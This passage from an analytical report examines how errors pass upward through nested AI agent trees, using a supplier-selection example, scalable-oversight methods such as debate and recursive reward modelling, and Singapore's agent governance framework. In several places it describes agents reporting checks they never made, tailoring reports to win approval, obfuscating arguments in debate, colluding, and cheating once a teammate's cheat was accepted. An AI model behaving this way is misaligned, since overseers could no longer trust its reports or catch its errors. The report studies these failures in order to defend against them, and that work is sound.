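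1. Each sub-orchestrator checks its leaves' reports against the sources and accepts only correct ones.
2. If an agent has accepted only correct reports, and its parent confirms that it combined them correctly, then its own report is correct.
3. Correctness therefore passes from level to level up to the root, and a person checks how the root combined the last set of reports.

Checking a combining step requires reading the reports that went in as well as the one that came out. In the supplier tree, the person would read the root's recommendation and the three regional reports. The root would read the three regional reports and the nine leaf reports behind them. The number of reports each checker reads doesn't grow with depth. With five combining layers instead of two, the tree would have 364 agents, but the person would still read four reports and no agent would need to read more than 12.

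Today, however, the root usually couldn't check a combining step this way, because it sees only its direct children's reports.

The argument also assumes that the checks are accurate, the reports faithfully describe the work, the parts together make up the whole task, and someone can locate an error.

### The premises in the supplier tree

Mathematical induction holds through any number of levels because each step is certain, but when each step is only 99% reliable, confidence in the whole falls as the tree grows. If each agent's work has an independent 1% chance of containing an error that its checker misses, there is an 88% chance that all the work in the supplier tree is sound, and only a 3% chance in the 364-agent tree. Many of those errors would not affect the recommendation, but the person at the top can't tell which ones would.

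A checker's average accuracy can also be misleading, because parents don't pick reports at random. Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, shows this for agents that request permission to take irreversible actions, and the same arithmetic applies to reports. Suppose 5% of approved certificate checks are wrong, but all the errors concern the cheaper half of suppliers, some of which save money by letting certificates lapse. The error rate for that half is then 10%. A sub-orchestrator that always recommends a supplier from the cheaper half therefore passes a wrong approval to its parent 10% of the time, and a root that prefers the cheapest of the regional recommendations may raise the rate again. Wang requires a valid risk estimate to account for all the information used in the selection.

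Faithful reports matter because the checks above the leaves compare reports with each other. If a leaf wrote "confirmed in the issuer's register" without opening the register, the northern sub-orchestrator could combine its three reports perfectly, the root could confirm that it had, and the regional report would still be false. Unsupported claims are common enough in coding agents' reports that a developer can't assume the reports are faithful.

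A parent with only one child on each question is also poorly placed to notice when that child is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments on consultancy, in which a judge questions a single model that argues for one answer. When that model had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than when two models argued for opposing answers. In consultancies with human participants, many mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

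Accurate checks and faithful reports won't cover a question that was left out of every brief. The leaves look up prices, delivery records and safety certificates. If the component also needs an export licence, the manufacturer could still choose a supplier that can't ship it, even though all nine reports and all four combinations are correct.

An expired certificate is easy to find once somebody opens the register, but some errors are much harder to locate. For example, the root might prefer supplier B because of a cost forecast with 200 lines. A checker considers each line 99.5% likely to be right and objects to none of them. If errors in the lines are independent, there is only a 37% chance that all 200 are right. The checker knows that the forecast probably contains a mistake but can't identify a line that is wrong.

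### The idea's origins in training

The inductive argument comes from scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI work that is too large or difficult for them to inspect. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier ones, and tested it on algorithmic tasks.

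*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a person answers questions with a model's help, and the model is trained to imitate their joint answers. The person then works with the improved model, which can help with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Each time the target of the imitation changes, the person and the model together inspect the model in training.

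Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In ordinary reward modelling, a model learns from people's feedback which behaviour to reward, and an agent then trains on those rewards. In the recursive version, as the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes it, the first agent learns from human feedback alone, and each trained agent then helps to judge its successor on more complex tasks.

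Here the induction runs over generations of models instead of levels in a tree. If one generation gives trustworthy help, people can use that help to judge the next one correctly, and so on. A flaw that people miss in one generation can affect how they judge all the later ones.

### Judging summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tested the idea on an actual tree by training versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels. A program split each book into passages, and the model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of summaries until one summary covered the whole book. An average book had about 200 passages and 20 summaries at the next level, and most trees had three levels of combining.

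People judged each summary only against its direct input, which above the bottom level was other summaries, so they did not need to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that judgements on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per data point.

For the final test, people did read the books, which were 40 popular titles published in 2020, and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but the model's summaries were on average significantly worse than those written by people. The whole-book scores were also significantly lower than those for any individual task in the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this difference to errors that accumulate at each level.

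A model's summary of a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* shows how an error can pass the check at every layer. In the passage, a character asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means a dance. The model saw only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Someone judging the summary against that passage alone would have little reason to object, and every higher-level summary could repeat the mistake and still be faithful to its input.

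The method also had trouble with themes that run through a book. Small signs of growing love or resentment may each be too minor to include in a summary, like the three late deliveries with a common cause. In a mystery, the model may leave out a detail before its importance becomes clear.

Training the upper levels was also difficult. Models trained only on the first group of passages and the summary that combines them did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspect this is partly because training changes the lower summaries, so the upper levels keep receiving inputs unlike the ones they learned from.

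The experiment shows that good scores at each node don't guarantee a good result for the whole. It doesn't show how much of the loss came from combining the summaries, because the individual summaries were imperfect too. It also used GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, far fewer than current models can.

Wu and colleagues describe a better standard, but they did not use it because the models had a short context and it would have meant more work for the human judges. Under this standard, a judge would compare each summary with the whole part of the book it covers, using the lower summaries as an aid and opening the original text when those summaries were confusing or contradictory. For the northern report, a judge would check whether B's certificate is valid as well as whether the report agrees with the leaf that checked the certificate.

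### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In debate, another method from scalable oversight, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges. In the recursive form, one debater splits a claim into subclaims, the other chooses one to challenge, and they repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for the person to judge. Following one path takes far less work than visiting every leaf. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that visiting every leaf of a tree with q branches at each of d levels takes q^d queries, or a million for ten branches and six levels.

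One path is enough only if the challenger knows where to look. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, report on debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. They discovered that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument, and it has three properties:

- A small number of flawed steps makes the argument invalid.
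- The argument is so large that a simple search is unlikely to find them.
- Neither debater knows where they are.

The honest debater can then say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can raise the same objection to a long, correct argument, and the judge has no good way to tell the two cases apart.

Barnes and Christiano give a simple illustration using RSA-2048, a large number that is the product of smaller primes but is extremely hard to factor. To argue falsely that it has no smaller prime factors, a debater picks a number X and claims that there are none below X and none above it. At least one claim is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. A judge might learn to distrust this trick, but the misleading physics arguments were harder to recognise because honest arguments were also long and depended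 on many steps. In one comparison, the debaters had about 30 claims after expanding less than half of the honest argument. The largest disagreement among the lowest-level claims was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a large argument only if checking steps at random would reveal a flaw. This requires the argument to be fairly small, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. The certificate checks in the supplier tree meet the first condition, since a person can open all nine certificates. The 200-line forecast might meet the second, depending on the price gap. A few small mistakes won't change the recommendation if B is 20% cheaper than its rivals, but a single one could if B is only 0.1% cheaper.

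The physics debates don't show how often agent trees produce such arguments. But a tree of honest agents can have the same problem, because a report that depends on hundreds of slightly doubtful steps is just as hard to check.

### Shifting the burden of proof

One response is to give up recursion. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier protocol that requires debaters to write out the full argument in a form that people can judge. An efficient honest debater can then always win, but a programmer, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the human-readable version of a computation can be too long to produce even when the AI's version is short.

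Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol that keeps recursion but changes who has to find the flaw. A prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator assigns each one a probability. The prover must then choose a subclaim and argue that its probability is too high or too low. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

In the supplier tree, the northern sub-orchestrator could act as the prover and the root as the estimator. The root might give "B's certificate is valid" a probability of 60%. The root would no longer accept "valid" by default without evidence, so the sub-orchestrator would have to show that 60% is too low, perhaps by producing the register entry.

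Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computation comparable to the prover's, even if the prover obfuscates. But an honest prover can win only if it finds a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. If the case for supplier B depends on all 200 lines of the forecast being right, it is unstable, because lowering the probability of each line from 99.5% to 99% cuts the chance that all are right from 37% to 13%.

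The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, so it loses some correct findings to avoid accepting false ones, like a parent agent with a high catch rate and low retention. The current version of the proof, from July 2026, corrects an error in how an earlier version defined stability.

None of this ensures that the original split was complete. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* assigns that check to a fixed "one-step aggregator", which accepts or rejects each proposed split. A debater can lose immediately for proposing a split it rejects. For the supplier task, the aggregator would need the information that an export licence belongs on the list.

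Experiments on debate cover a narrower range than the theory. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested debate as a training method on mathematics, scoring only final answers and not the reasoning behind them. The judge's performance stayed stable, but the trained model's accuracy levelled off. The paper warns that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones in tasks without an objective answer.

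### Signed attestations

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero presented Google DeepMind's framework for delegation in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026). The framework relies on contracts and signatures, and it covers chains in which agents may belong to different companies. The paper distinguishes outcome monitoring, which examines the finished result, from process monitoring, which follows intermediate states, resource use and methods. Process monitoring takes more resources, but the paper treats it as essential for critical or long tasks.

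Suppose agent X delegates to agent Y, which passes part of the work to agent Z. X may be unable to monitor Z because X has no contract with Z, because Y may not want to reveal its supplier, or because the agents may use different monitoring systems. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that Y monitor Z, summarise how Z did (for example, with a quality score of 0.87), sign the summary cryptographically and send it to X. X monitors Y's ability to monitor Z. If Z's mistake causes X a loss, X holds Y responsible, and Y seeks compensation from Z.

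This is the inductive argument with signatures added. When Y delivers its work, X checks the part that Y did itself, then checks the signed attestation for the part that Z did. A valid signature proves who signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the signer judged the work correctly. If a leaf misreads the expired certificate and the northern sub-orchestrator signs an attestation that gives the check a high quality score, the root receives a wrong attestation with a valid signature.

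The framework also includes zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. These have a similar limit, because a program can run correctly on an outdated copy of the certificate.

Tomašev and colleagues recognise that X must be able to trust Y's verification, and propose that a trusted third party certify Y's monitoring process. A useful certificate for a sub-orchestrator would give its catch rate and retention on planted errors in similar tasks. Even then, a sub-orchestrator with a certified catch rate of 70% would pass 30% of wrong reports, all with valid signatures. Certification also moves part of the problem to the certifier, whose tests would have to be accurate.

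Certificates can also become outdated. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes that any change to an agent's weights or architecture cancel its certification, that its certified scores decay over time, and that auditors make random checks. He rates a delegation chain by its weakest member, so a strong agent can't raise the rating of a chain that includes a weak one. But a chain of thirty equally good agents gets the same rating as a chain of three, even though the longer chain has more places for an error to enter.

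Another rule in Google DeepMind's framework, contract-first decomposition, allows an agent to delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. Otherwise, the agent must keep splitting the task until the available tests can check each part. This makes individual checks more accurate, but the parts can end up covering less of the original task. A program can verify that a certificate number matches the register, but it can't as easily verify that a supplier is a sensible choice, and there may be no test for considerations that don't belong to any one part.

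### Liability firebreaks

In a long chain, a user can't reasonably audit agents many levels down, and responsibility can become so diffuse that nobody answers for the result. Tomašev and colleagues suggest liability firebreaks, which are stopping points that the contract sets in advance. On reaching one, an agent must do one of two things:

- Accept full liability for everything below it, in effect insuring the user against its subagents' failures.
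- Stop and ask the human for renewed authority.

A firebreak at the northern sub-orchestrator would force this choice before the root could use the sub-orchestrator's recommendation. If another company runs the sub-orchestrator, that company would have to pay for a bad purchase, so it has a reason to make sure that someone opens the register. If the manufacturer runs all thirteen agents, it bears the loss either way, so accepting liability changes little and the only effective part of the firebreak is the requirement to stop and ask.

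Liability compensates the user after an error and gives the liable company a reason to check, but it doesn't detect errors by itself. For irreversible actions, where compensation may not be enough, Tomašev and colleagues call for stricter firebreaks.

Stopping to ask a person only helps if that person has the time and information to decide. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests may start approving them without much thought. They also warn against adding a person to the chain just to take the blame for decisions that person can't control. Asking the manufacturer to approve "three certified suppliers" would put it in that position, because the request leaves out that nobody has confirmed one of the certificates. Identifying that certificate in the request would give the manufacturer something to decide.

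### Reports written to win approval

Attestation works best if an agent's report is an honest attempt to describe the work. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) examines reports whose real function is to secure approval. Lumbroso calls language cybernetic when it is meant to bring about an action, and epistemic when it conveys an understanding that the listener can check. Both uses are legitimate. The danger is text that looks like an explanation but is tailored to what the reader will approve, whether or not it is true.

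Such an agent learns what its supervisor accepts instead of learning the task, much like a model trained to please its grader. In a tree, each layer works to its own approximation of what the layer above accepts, and Lumbroso argues that the errors compound without being noticed. For example, the northern sub-orchestrator might learn that the root sends back reports with caveats, and the root might learn that the manufacturer prefers a single clear recommendation. Each would satisfy the level above, but the doubt about B's certificate would be lost.

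Lumbroso's remedy is a record of reasons that someone at any level can retrieve and check, so that they don't have to trust every intermediary. A reason is legible if a third party can read it, contestable if it includes what would overturn it, and verifiable if someone can check it against what the agent does. For every consequential choice, the agent should record what would have made it choose differently. The northern sub-orchestrator might write that it accepted the certificate because the register gives an expiry date in 2028, and that it would have rejected the certificate if it expired before delivery.

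An agent can invent such a condition, but a developer can test it by changing the expiry date in the saved leaf report, rerunning the sub-orchestrator and seeing whether it rejects the certificate. Lumbroso's reconstruction test works on this principle, scoring a record by whether a second reader can use it to predict what the agent does when circumstances change. The developer's test is similar to a planted-error test, except that the agent's stated reason determines which error to plant. Lumbroso also describes a convention requiring every completion report to list what the agent did not verify. A leaf that never opened the register would then have to admit it or make a specific false claim that someone could check.

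Lumbroso offers only illustrations of how well this works, mainly three of his own projects, which had no comparison group. The research he cites on human readers gives some indirect support. One study found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In another, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency.

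### Automatic checks at every delegation

Some checks don't require judgement, and a fixed program can make them at every level. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes such a program for government agent systems. Whenever one agent delegates to another, the program issues a signed token that lists what the second agent may do. Each token links to the one before it, so an auditor can trace an action back to the person who authorised it.

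The inductive argument works well for permissions. The program rejects any token that grants more authority than the delegating agent has. If every child's permissions are a subset of its parent's, no leaf can have a permission that the root lacks, however deep the tree. The program can check each subset relation exactly, without relying on a report or a model's output, but the guarantee still depends on the program being correct and secure.

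Patil adds three checks on what the agents do and tests them on 516 scenarios, of which 150 are attacks.

| Check | What the program examines | Attacks caught when used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | Whether the delegated task fits the user's original request | 20 of 150 |
| During the work | Whether each call to an outside service is on the permitted list | 130 of 150 |
| After the work | Whether the output's type is on the permitted list | 20 of 150 |
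| All three | | 150 of 150 |

The three checks together blocked none of the 366 legitimate scenarios. The output check caught all 20 attacks in which an agent made a permitted call but produced a forbidden kind of output, such as a demographic profile from an agent that was supposed to return records. The check that runs before the work begins, which uses a language model as well as fixed rules, caught only 3 of the 23 harmful tasks that attackers disguised with careful wording.

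The perfect combined score is weaker evidence than it looks because Patil designed both the defence and the benchmark, and built each category of attack so that at least one of the checks could catch it. The system also blocked all 45 attempts in a separate test with different strategies, but Patil acknowledges that a benchmark built by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

For aggregation, the more serious limitation is that the output check covers only the label for the type of output, not the content. Patil introduces the problem with a chain of agents that ends by recommending that someone be denied benefits because of a misinterpreted lab value. The output check would let that recommendation through if its label was on the permitted list, and the same is true of a false "certificate valid" labelled as a certificate status. Patil describes checking the content within a permitted type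 as an open problem.

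## What official guidance and developers' rules require

Governments and companies have written detailed rules about what an agent may do, but much less about how an agent should judge reports from other agents. Five questions about nested systems show this difference: what authority an agent can pass down, what a report passed up should contain, who tests the decisions of agents in the middle, what is kept in the logs, and when a person has to approve.

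### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's telecommunications and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has addressed all five. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) sets out recommended practices, not legal duties, for organisations that build or buy agents. IMDA published version 1.0 in January and version 1.5 on 20 May, after more than 60 companies had commented.

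The framework describes three ways to arrange several agents. Agents can work in sequence, each on the previous one's output. A supervisor can coordinate specialised agents and call them as tools. Agents can also work as a swarm, running at the same time and handing tasks to one another. Hybrids are possible, but none of the three has a supervisor that works for another supervisor. The framework discusses layered delegation mainly as an unsolved identity problem, because current login systems are designed for a single individual and work poorly when agents start sub-agents.

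Version 1.5 adds a section on multi-agent risk. It covers agents that interpret the user's intent differently, have conflicting goals, or collude without being told to, as well as mistakes that grow as they pass from step to step. In IMDA's example, an agent in a supply chain invents an inventory figure, and later steps order too much or too little stock. No agent questions the figure, so the example corresponds to the supplier calculation with a catch rate of zero.

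IMDA also warns that agents working together can behave in ways that nobody could predict by testing each one individually, which is a reason not to test only the leaf agents. The new version lists system complexity among the factors that make harm more likely, so an organisation that followed it would rate the supplier tree as riskier than a single agent doing the same nine checks.

Some of the advice makes nesting more likely. In a case study on OpenClaw, IMDA advises against one "all-powerful" agent and recommends several agents with narrow rules. This limits the damage any one of them can do, but another agent or a person then has to combine their reports.

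### Authority on the way down

The framework's most specific rules cover permissions. By default, an agent's authority should cover only what its task needs, expire after a set time or session, and not be transferable to other agents. The agent should have a defined way to request more authority. A person can't give an agent more authority than the person has. The organisation should use a central system to issue each agent its own cryptographically verifiable identity, and tie that identity to a supervising agent, a user or a department. Version 1.0 already limited what a person can grant, but the default against transfer is new.

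Read strictly, that default rules out an ordinary kind of delegation. Suppose the manufacturer lets the root open the certificate issuer's register. The root could not pass that access to the northern sub-orchestrator, and the sub-orchestrator could not pass it to the leaf for B. The organisation would have to issue permissions to all thirteen agents separately, which is awkward when orchestrators create agents during a run. Patil's signed tokens instead let each agent pass on a subset of its own authority. IMDA does not specify which approach suits a nested system.

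Tight permissions can also make checking worse. The northern sub-orchestrator's job is to combine three reports, so under a rule of minimum access it might not be able to open the register. It could then check B's certificate only by asking the leaf that made the mistake. A developer who wants a high catch rate has to count checking as part of the sub-orchestrator's task and give it read access to the register.

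One of the framework's case studies is an extreme example of this trade-off. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, runs a payroll agent whose credential limits which employee records it may use each month and how much it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The agent never sees a salary or a bank account number, so it can't leak one, but it also can't notice that a salary looks wrong. That check has to happen inside the secure hardware, which gives the agent only a coded reason when it flags a problem.

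### Reports on the way up

In version 1.5, IMDA added recommendations that agents communicate in structured formats with typed fields instead of free text, and that organisations limit the memory that agents share.

The stated reason for typed fields is to reduce the risk of unintended instructions passing from one agent to another. A false report can still fit the format, because "valid" is an acceptable value for a "certificate" field whether or not the certificate is valid. But a developer could make reports easier to check by requiring fields for the expiry date, the source and anything the leaf could not verify. The sub-orchestrator could then test these details, and it would be more likely to notice an empty field than a missing sentence. Limits on shared memory may improve quality too, because the agents in Vaid's experiments were far more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate's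 cheat accepted.

Claude Code scans subagents' final reports for imitated system messages and mentions of permissions. This check also concerns authority more than accuracy.

The framework comes closest to addressing the content of reports when it suggests that agents monitor other agents in real time and flag anomalies or inconsistencies. Such a monitor might notice that the leaf agent for B reported B's certificate as valid, while the leaf agent for C found a trade notice listing it as lapsed. IMDA gives no figure for how many inconsistencies a monitor should catch.

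### Tests of the decisions in between

In both versions of the framework, IMDA advises organisations to test agents across their entire workflow, including reasoning and tool calls, and not only on the final output. It also advises testing agents individually and together, for example to see how the others react when an attacker has compromised one of them.

Together, the two recommendations come close to level-by-level evaluation, because testing every agent individually includes testing each sub-orchestrator. But a developer could follow both and still learn little about aggregation. The framework suggests testing whether an agent completes its task accurately, follows company policy, calls the right tools correctly, and handles errors and unusual cases. A sub-orchestrator that copies "certificate valid" into its report calls no tool, breaks no policy and appears to have done its job. The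 test reveals the failure only if the tester includes a false report from a child agent, and the framework leaves that choice to the tester.

IMDA also warns, in version 1.5, that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did. A sub-orchestrator's account of why it accepted a report therefore can't replace a test that changes the report.

Logged reasoning can still help explain a failure. Google and three Singapore government bodies tested an agent that helps people apply for social assistance, and in many cases it included personal details that the application did not need. The completed form would have revealed these details but not why the agent included them. In the log, the agent sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to include everything it had received. A parent agent that made the same assumption would copy all its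 children's findings upward.

The framework's case studies include a more systematic test of access. Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, examined the internal agent system of City Developments, a property company, using seven user accounts and four areas of business data. Its testers logged in with restricted accounts, worked indirect questions about forbidden areas into long conversations, and compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts. None of the case studies tests a combining step in similar detail.

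Singapore has since published separate guidelines for testing agents, the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability, which appeared on 14 October. The kit extends IMDA's voluntary guidelines, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The digital ministry, MDDI, had promised the agent guidelines in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, its announcement of version 1.0 of the framework. In *Opening keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo called for tests that cover intermediate steps and orchestration as well as the output.

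The toolkit described in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) checks which tools agents use, what information they access, what decisions they make along the way, whether they take mistaken or unauthorised actions, whether they respect their permissions, and whether safeguards work. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) describes a four-step process in which organisations identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting.

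"Decisions along the way" would include an aggregation decision. Neither Chee nor AsiaOne mentions a pass mark or a separate score for how an agent handles other agents' reports. On the same day, Singapore named the first five firms accredited to test AI applications. According to AsiaOne, accreditation recognises specific testing skills and does not mean a firm can test every type of system. A company with a nested system would therefore need to ask whether a firm has tested orchestrators. The guidance may change again. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that the government is strengthening its frameworks for increasingly autonomous agents.

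Organisations must also decide when to retest. In version 1.5 of its guidance, IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refined prompts, and a full review for material changes, such as a new model. But prompt changes may not be minor for agents that work with other agents. In Vaid's experiments, adding one sentence about how the system accepts code made lone agents cheat far more often. A developer would do better to retest an orchestrator whenever its instructions change.

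### Logs

IMDA recommends logging each step of a workflow and the interactions between agents. In a nested system, the interaction records are the most valuable part of the log because they show what each parent agent received.

Version 1.5 adds that nobody should be able to delete the records of failures. But an organisation often doesn't know at the time which runs have failed. The manufacturer might discover B's expired certificate months after the purchase, while Claude Code deletes its transcripts after 30 days by default. To keep the records of failures, the organisation has to keep all its records for as long as it might take to discover errors.

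It also has to decide what to watch most closely. The framework gives priority to high-risk activities such as payments and database changes. Accepting a report is neither a payment nor a database change, even when a payment depends on the report.

### Human approval

Under the framework, a person should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments, and anything unusual. Users can add their own checkpoints, such as for purchases above a certain amount. In the supplier tree, most of these rules would put the person's approval just before the purchase.

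IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and clear, without long logs or raw data. Version 1.5 of its guidance adds that a request should make the risk clear and include useful data such as a confidence score. At the top of a nested system, though, a short request is a summary of summaries. The root's confidence score would be useful only if the root is well calibrated and the agents below have passed their uncertainty up to it.

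A person can also step in earlier. Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, uses agents to read clients' financial documents and draft a memo on the source of their wealth. People review the work after the agents assess the documents and again before the bank relies on the memo. In the supplier tree, a person could similarly review the three regional reports before the root combines them, though this would not be practical with hundreds of reports.

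In version 1.5 of the framework, IMDA also recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes and how long they take, since few changes or fast responses may mean that they are approving everything without really checking. The rate of rejections and changes is informative only with a fairly large sample. If the root is right 95% of the time, even a perfect reviewer would have a 36% chance of finding nothing to override in 20 requests. Over 60 requests, that chance falls to about 5%.

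The same indicator would work for a parent agent, although the framework applies it only to people. At the supplier tree's error rate, the invented sub-orchestrator from the frozen-report test would reject about 8% of its children's reports, while one that accepted everything would reject none. A developer can calculate the rejection rate from ordinary traces without knowing which reports were wrong. The rate would reveal a parent that never checks reports, but not one that rejects 8% of them and chooses the wrong ones.

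### Rules that companies set for their own agents

Companies' own rules also tend to apply to actions. The framework describes the rules for CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. CodeBuddy can read files without approval, but it needs approval to edit them in each session and to run shell commands. Approval for a shell command remains in force for that project or command, though the user may still have to approve a command that looks suspicious, even if it resembles an approved one. An agent that combines reports may only need to read them, so under rules like these it could accept, reject or merge them without approval.

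Dayos, a company that automates business software, classifies its IT tickets by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and waits for an engineer to approve the fix. It does not handle the riskiest 10%. For the automated tickets, the agent records a confidence score and its reasons for the classification, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. This process checks an intermediate decision, though one about routing rather than aggregation.

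Reversibility is a poor guide to the risk of a decision made in the middle of a tree. If the northern sub-orchestrator accepts a false report, the root can still reverse the mistake until the manufacturer buys. A scheme that judges risk by reversibility could therefore rate the acceptance as low risk, even if nobody looks at the report again.

The default nesting limits in Codex and Claude Code have a similar gap, because they don't depend on how well the layers perform.

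Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company that builds agents for security and compliance work, has the rule that comes nearest to a measurable requirement for an intermediate step. Its system, TracyAI, answers security questionnaires with hundreds of questions by searching past questionnaires, policies and a folder of evidence. After the agent drafts an answer, two checks follow:

- A model judges whether the draft answers the question, whether the retrieved evidence supports it, and whether it contains any invented claims.
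- A program calculates scores for qualities such as faithfulness to the evidence and relevance to the question.

The system ends the attempt if the draft does not reach the passing threshold on both checks within three rounds. A financial institution in Hong Kong used TracyAI to cut the time for a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes.

The threshold is a numerical gate on an intermediate result, but it is one company's choice. IMDA presents it as an example and neither asks others to adopt a threshold nor suggests a value. The check measures whether an answer agrees with its evidence, so it would not catch the supplier error if the evidence was out of date.

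Cyber Sierra had this problem early in development. Its agent gave inaccurate answers because it relied on expired documents, or on old questionnaires based on documents that had since expired. The company fixed this outside the agent by adding version numbers and expiry dates to its document collection, so that the system used only current documents.

### Risk lists and security controls

Security guidance also covers the spread of errors. The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) lists the ten main risks of agents. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* summarises the eighth, cascading failures, as a single fault that spreads across agents, tools and workflows until it affects the whole system. The false report on supplier B fits this description, even though no attacker is involved.

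Two neighbouring risks on the list are that attackers forge or intercept messages between agents, and that people's trust is abused to get unsafe approvals. Protection against forgery, such as a signed attestation, would not stop the report on B.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on more detailed security controls. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, a control overlay is a fully specified set of cybersecurity controls, with guidance, that adapts a general baseline to a particular use. NIST lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as separate uses. It describes them in similar terms, but adds that multi-agent systems can coordinate actions. That description covers agents working as peers as well as agents arranged in a tree.

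These overlays address cybersecurity risks, so they are most likely to help with authority and logging. They are less likely to help with errors that aren't security breaches, such as a leaf agent misreading a certificate.

### The five questions compared

The table compares Singapore's three texts with the company rules described in the framework. It leaves out OWASP's headings, which name risks, and NIST's use cases, which name types of system.

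| Question | Version 1.0 (January) | Version 1.5 (May) | Testing kit (October) | Company rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority passed down | People can't grant more than they have; organisations record what they grant | Adds limits on time and transfer, and central control of identities | Checks whether agents respect their permissions | Terminal 3 caps each month's transfer; Tencent requires approval for edits and commands |
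| Reports passed up | Mentions cascading effects as a risk | Adds typed fields and limits on shared memory | Checks what information agents access | Cyber Sierra checks draft answers against the evidence |
| Tests of intermediate decisions | Entire workflow; agents individually and together | Same recommendations, with a warning that individual tests can miss emergent behaviour | Checks decisions along the way | Cyber Sierra sets a passing threshold; Dayos audits ticket classifications |
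| Logging | Each step and the interactions between agents | Adds protection against deleting records of failures | Includes analysis of logs | Terminal 3 keeps a tamper-proof record |
| Human approval | High-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions | Adds tracking of reviewers' changes and response times | Checks whether safeguards work | OCBC's bank reviews an intermediate result and the final memo |

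The comparison largely supports the hypothesis that these texts cover the authority passed down in more depth than the quality of the judgements passed up. Many of the rules on authority, such as an expiry time or a limit on a transfer, are precise enough for a program to enforce. The recommendations on reports mainly cover their format. Testing is a partial exception, since Singapore's guidance has recommended testing intermediate steps since its first version, but the recommendations don't specify how good an intermediate decision has to be.

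A practical reason for the imbalance is that a program can check a permission against a list in the same way for every task, while the right decision about a report depends on the task and the evidence. A regulator can't write a general rule that determines whether to accept the report on B, but it could require organisations to measure how often their orchestrators decide correctly.

None of Singapore's three texts is known to set such a requirement, and Cyber Sierra's threshold applies only to its own product. A requirement for the supplier tree could be that each parent catches more than two thirds of wrong reports. Above that rate, inherited errors shrink from level to level when a parent has three children. If the organisation had to show that a parent meets this requirement with a 95% interval entirely above two thirds, the parent would need to catch at least 48 of 60 planted errors.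 The invented sub-orchestrator caught 42 and would fail. The requirement would also need a minimum for retention.
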